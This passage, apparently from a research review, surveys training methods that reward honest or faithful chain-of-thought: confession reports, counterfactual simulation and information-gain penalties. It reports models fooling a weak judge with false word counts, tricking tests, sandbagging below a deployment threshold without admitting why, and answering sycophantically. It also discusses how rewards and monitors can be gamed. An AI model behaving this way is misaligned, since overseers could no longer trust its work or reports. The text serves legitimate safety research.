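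Under this reward, the model could collect points with sentences that were correct but added nothing, so Nie and colleagues introduced what they call an information gain penalty. It is based on similarity between sentences, not on log-probabilities. For each supported sentence, a program finds the most similar earlier sentence and checks whether the two mean nearly the same thing. The penalty is 0.2 for the first such repetition and grows by 0.2 with each one after it, so the first repetition still earns 0.8 and the fifth earns nothing. A separate penalty covers repeated phrases.

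The table shows averages over five sets of questions for the same small model. Accuracy is the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

| Training | Supported answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9% |
| Correct answers only | 77.3% | 38.7% |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| FaithRL without the penalty for empty steps | 77.9% | 61.1% |
| FaithRL without the second continuation | 67.2% | 54.3% |

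Continuing from the supported part of a trace had a much larger effect than the penalty. Training on correct answers alone made the answers better supported but the traces worse, while FaithRL improved both. In traces that led to correct answers, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. A larger model that was not used in training made these judgments, so it is less likely that the trained model had just learned to exploit the checker's errors.

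A writer could still pass both tests by listing different but irrelevant facts from the passage. If asked who won a match, it could report the stadium, the weather and the attendance before naming the winner. Every sentence would be supported by the passage, and none would repeat another. The method also can't detect errors in the passage, and it doesn't apply to a proof or a plan unless a checker can judge each step without a source text.

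*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, an untested proposal, would have one or more reviewer models judge which steps of a correct solution are useful. The total reward for the solution would be fixed and would go only to the steps the reviewers consider useful. The proposal argues that the writer can't gain from fooling the reviewers, because they don't decide how large the reward is. Fooling them can't raise the total, but it can change which tokens training makes more likely. If the reviewers mistake a decoy calculation for the decisive step, the decoy becomes more common and the decisive step gets no credit.

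### Rewarding a separate report for honesty

Penalizing a model for the content of its trace can teach it to conceal a thought or plan instead of abandoning it. OpenAI has tried to avoid this by not penalizing the trace and asking the model for a second text, which OpenAI calls a confession.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that asks the model, after it has answered, to list all the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and report anything it was unsure about. A separate judge model scores this report for completeness and accuracy. The score affects only the reward for the report, so a model that cheated on a test can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

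*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty should earn more reward even if the judge doesn't know whether the model really complied. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking the tests then earns more reward on average. Afterwards, denying the trick might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge, but the model can prove that it cheated by pointing to the line of code responsible. If the judge accepts this admission more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more than denying it.

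An experiment with a weak judge supports the argument. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words, and the judge accepted the false count. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, and by the end they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

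OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those without misbehavior, so the model failed to admit about 9% of its misbehavior if it misbehaved half the time, or 22% if it misbehaved a fifth of the time. Most of the missing admissions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed, and a report that wrongly claims success is still honest if the model believes it.

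The reward depends on what the judge accepts, so it favors honesty only when an admission is more convincing than a denial. An admission is probably more convincing when the cheating is blatant. But suppose a model has altered a measurement so subtly that the judge would notice only 1% of the time, and the judge would misunderstand a truthful explanation 10% of the time. The judge would then accept a denial 99% of the time and an admission 90% of the time. Listing a few trivial faults would make the denial look more sincere. To detect such denials, designers could plant faults and check whether the model reports them. As with spot checks in peer prediction, this works only if the model can't tell which cases are planted.

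Barak and colleagues used a test for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The prompt said that the developers wouldn't deploy the model if it scored above 50%. The model did worse on this test after confession training than before. In most of the failures, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

They also tested whether confessions help a monitor detect the influence of a hint or bias. In many cases a monitor given the confession did worse than one given the trace, though the confession sometimes helped. They regard the two as complementary. Confessions work even when the model writes no trace, which will matter more as models do more of their reasoning silently. But a trace can reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about, whereas a confession mostly covers what the model was asked.

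### Predicting behavior on altered inputs

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward traces for helping a second model, the simulator, predict how the model that wrote them would answer an altered version of the question. The simulator reads the original question, the trace and the answer before making its prediction.

Suppose again that a model copies "not prime" from a key and would have answered "prime" without it. If the trace gives only the factorization of 391, the simulator will predict "not prime" both with and without the key, and will be wrong about the answer without it. If the trace includes the fact that the key decided the answer, the simulator is much more likely to predict the change. The formula still rewards a successful prediction, but with the new target, reporting the cause of the answer raises the model's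 expected reward.

In their main experiments, Hase and Potts added cues to questions with two possible answers, such as the user's opinion or a leaked answer key, and removed them in the altered version. When the simulator failed, the program had the model rewrite its trace, in up to ten attempts, to say explicitly that the cue had influenced the model. Training then made successful traces more probable and unsuccessful ones less so. Reinforcement learning without rewriting took about five times as long to reach a similar score and did worse on cues it hadn't trained on. It also lengthened the traces from 137 to 187 words on average, while the method with rewriting hardly changed their length.

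The researchers scored a monitor on how well it could tell which answers a cue had changed, combining the share of changed answers it caught with the share of unchanged answers it correctly cleared. Training raised this score by about 35 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor caught 87% of the changed answers, up from 12%. False alarms were below 3%, so the model had not simply learned to report every cue as an influence.

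The training makes the model open about its sycophancy but doesn't reduce it. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had said he was saving, and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and called the matter minor. After training, it gave the same answer, but wrote that it considered the act unacceptable and would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

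The improvement carried over to new cues and new subjects, but it was much smaller for cues that argued against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. The monitor's score rose from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for the same model on cues that argued for an answer.

Hase and Potts also had a model write more varied alterations, such as asking for the least instead of the most, and trained on these separately. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the traces had become more informative. On the other two, the gain came from answers that had become easier to predict even without the trace. A writer can thus earn this reward by giving more predictable answers, without writing more informative traces. Training on either cues or these broader alterations didn't help with the other.

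A model could also earn most of the reward on cues by adding one accurate sentence about the cue to a trace that is otherwise false. The simulator can predict correctly if the trace indicates that the answer would change, and perhaps what it would change to, even if the trace gives no valid reasons. The rewriting encourages formulaic sentences like this because it asks for an explicit admission. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, warn that a trace that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. Scoring the simulator's prediction instead of searching for certain words partly addresses this concern, but the rewritten examples still teach the model to mention the cue.

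### Which property each design secures

In the table, "no" means that the reward doesn't require the property, although traces may still have it.

| Design | Truth | Honesty | Faithfulness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question hidden from the reader | no | no | no | yes, for the trained reader |
| Reward for dependence | no | no | partly, the answer has to depend on the trace | no |
| Reward for sufficiency | no | no | no | yes, for the verifier |
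| Steps checked against a passage | only as far as the passage is true | no | no | no |
| Separate report (confession) | where the judge can check the report | where an admission is more convincing than a denial | no, the trace earns nothing | no |
| Predicting answers to altered questions | no | no | partly, for influences like those in training | no |
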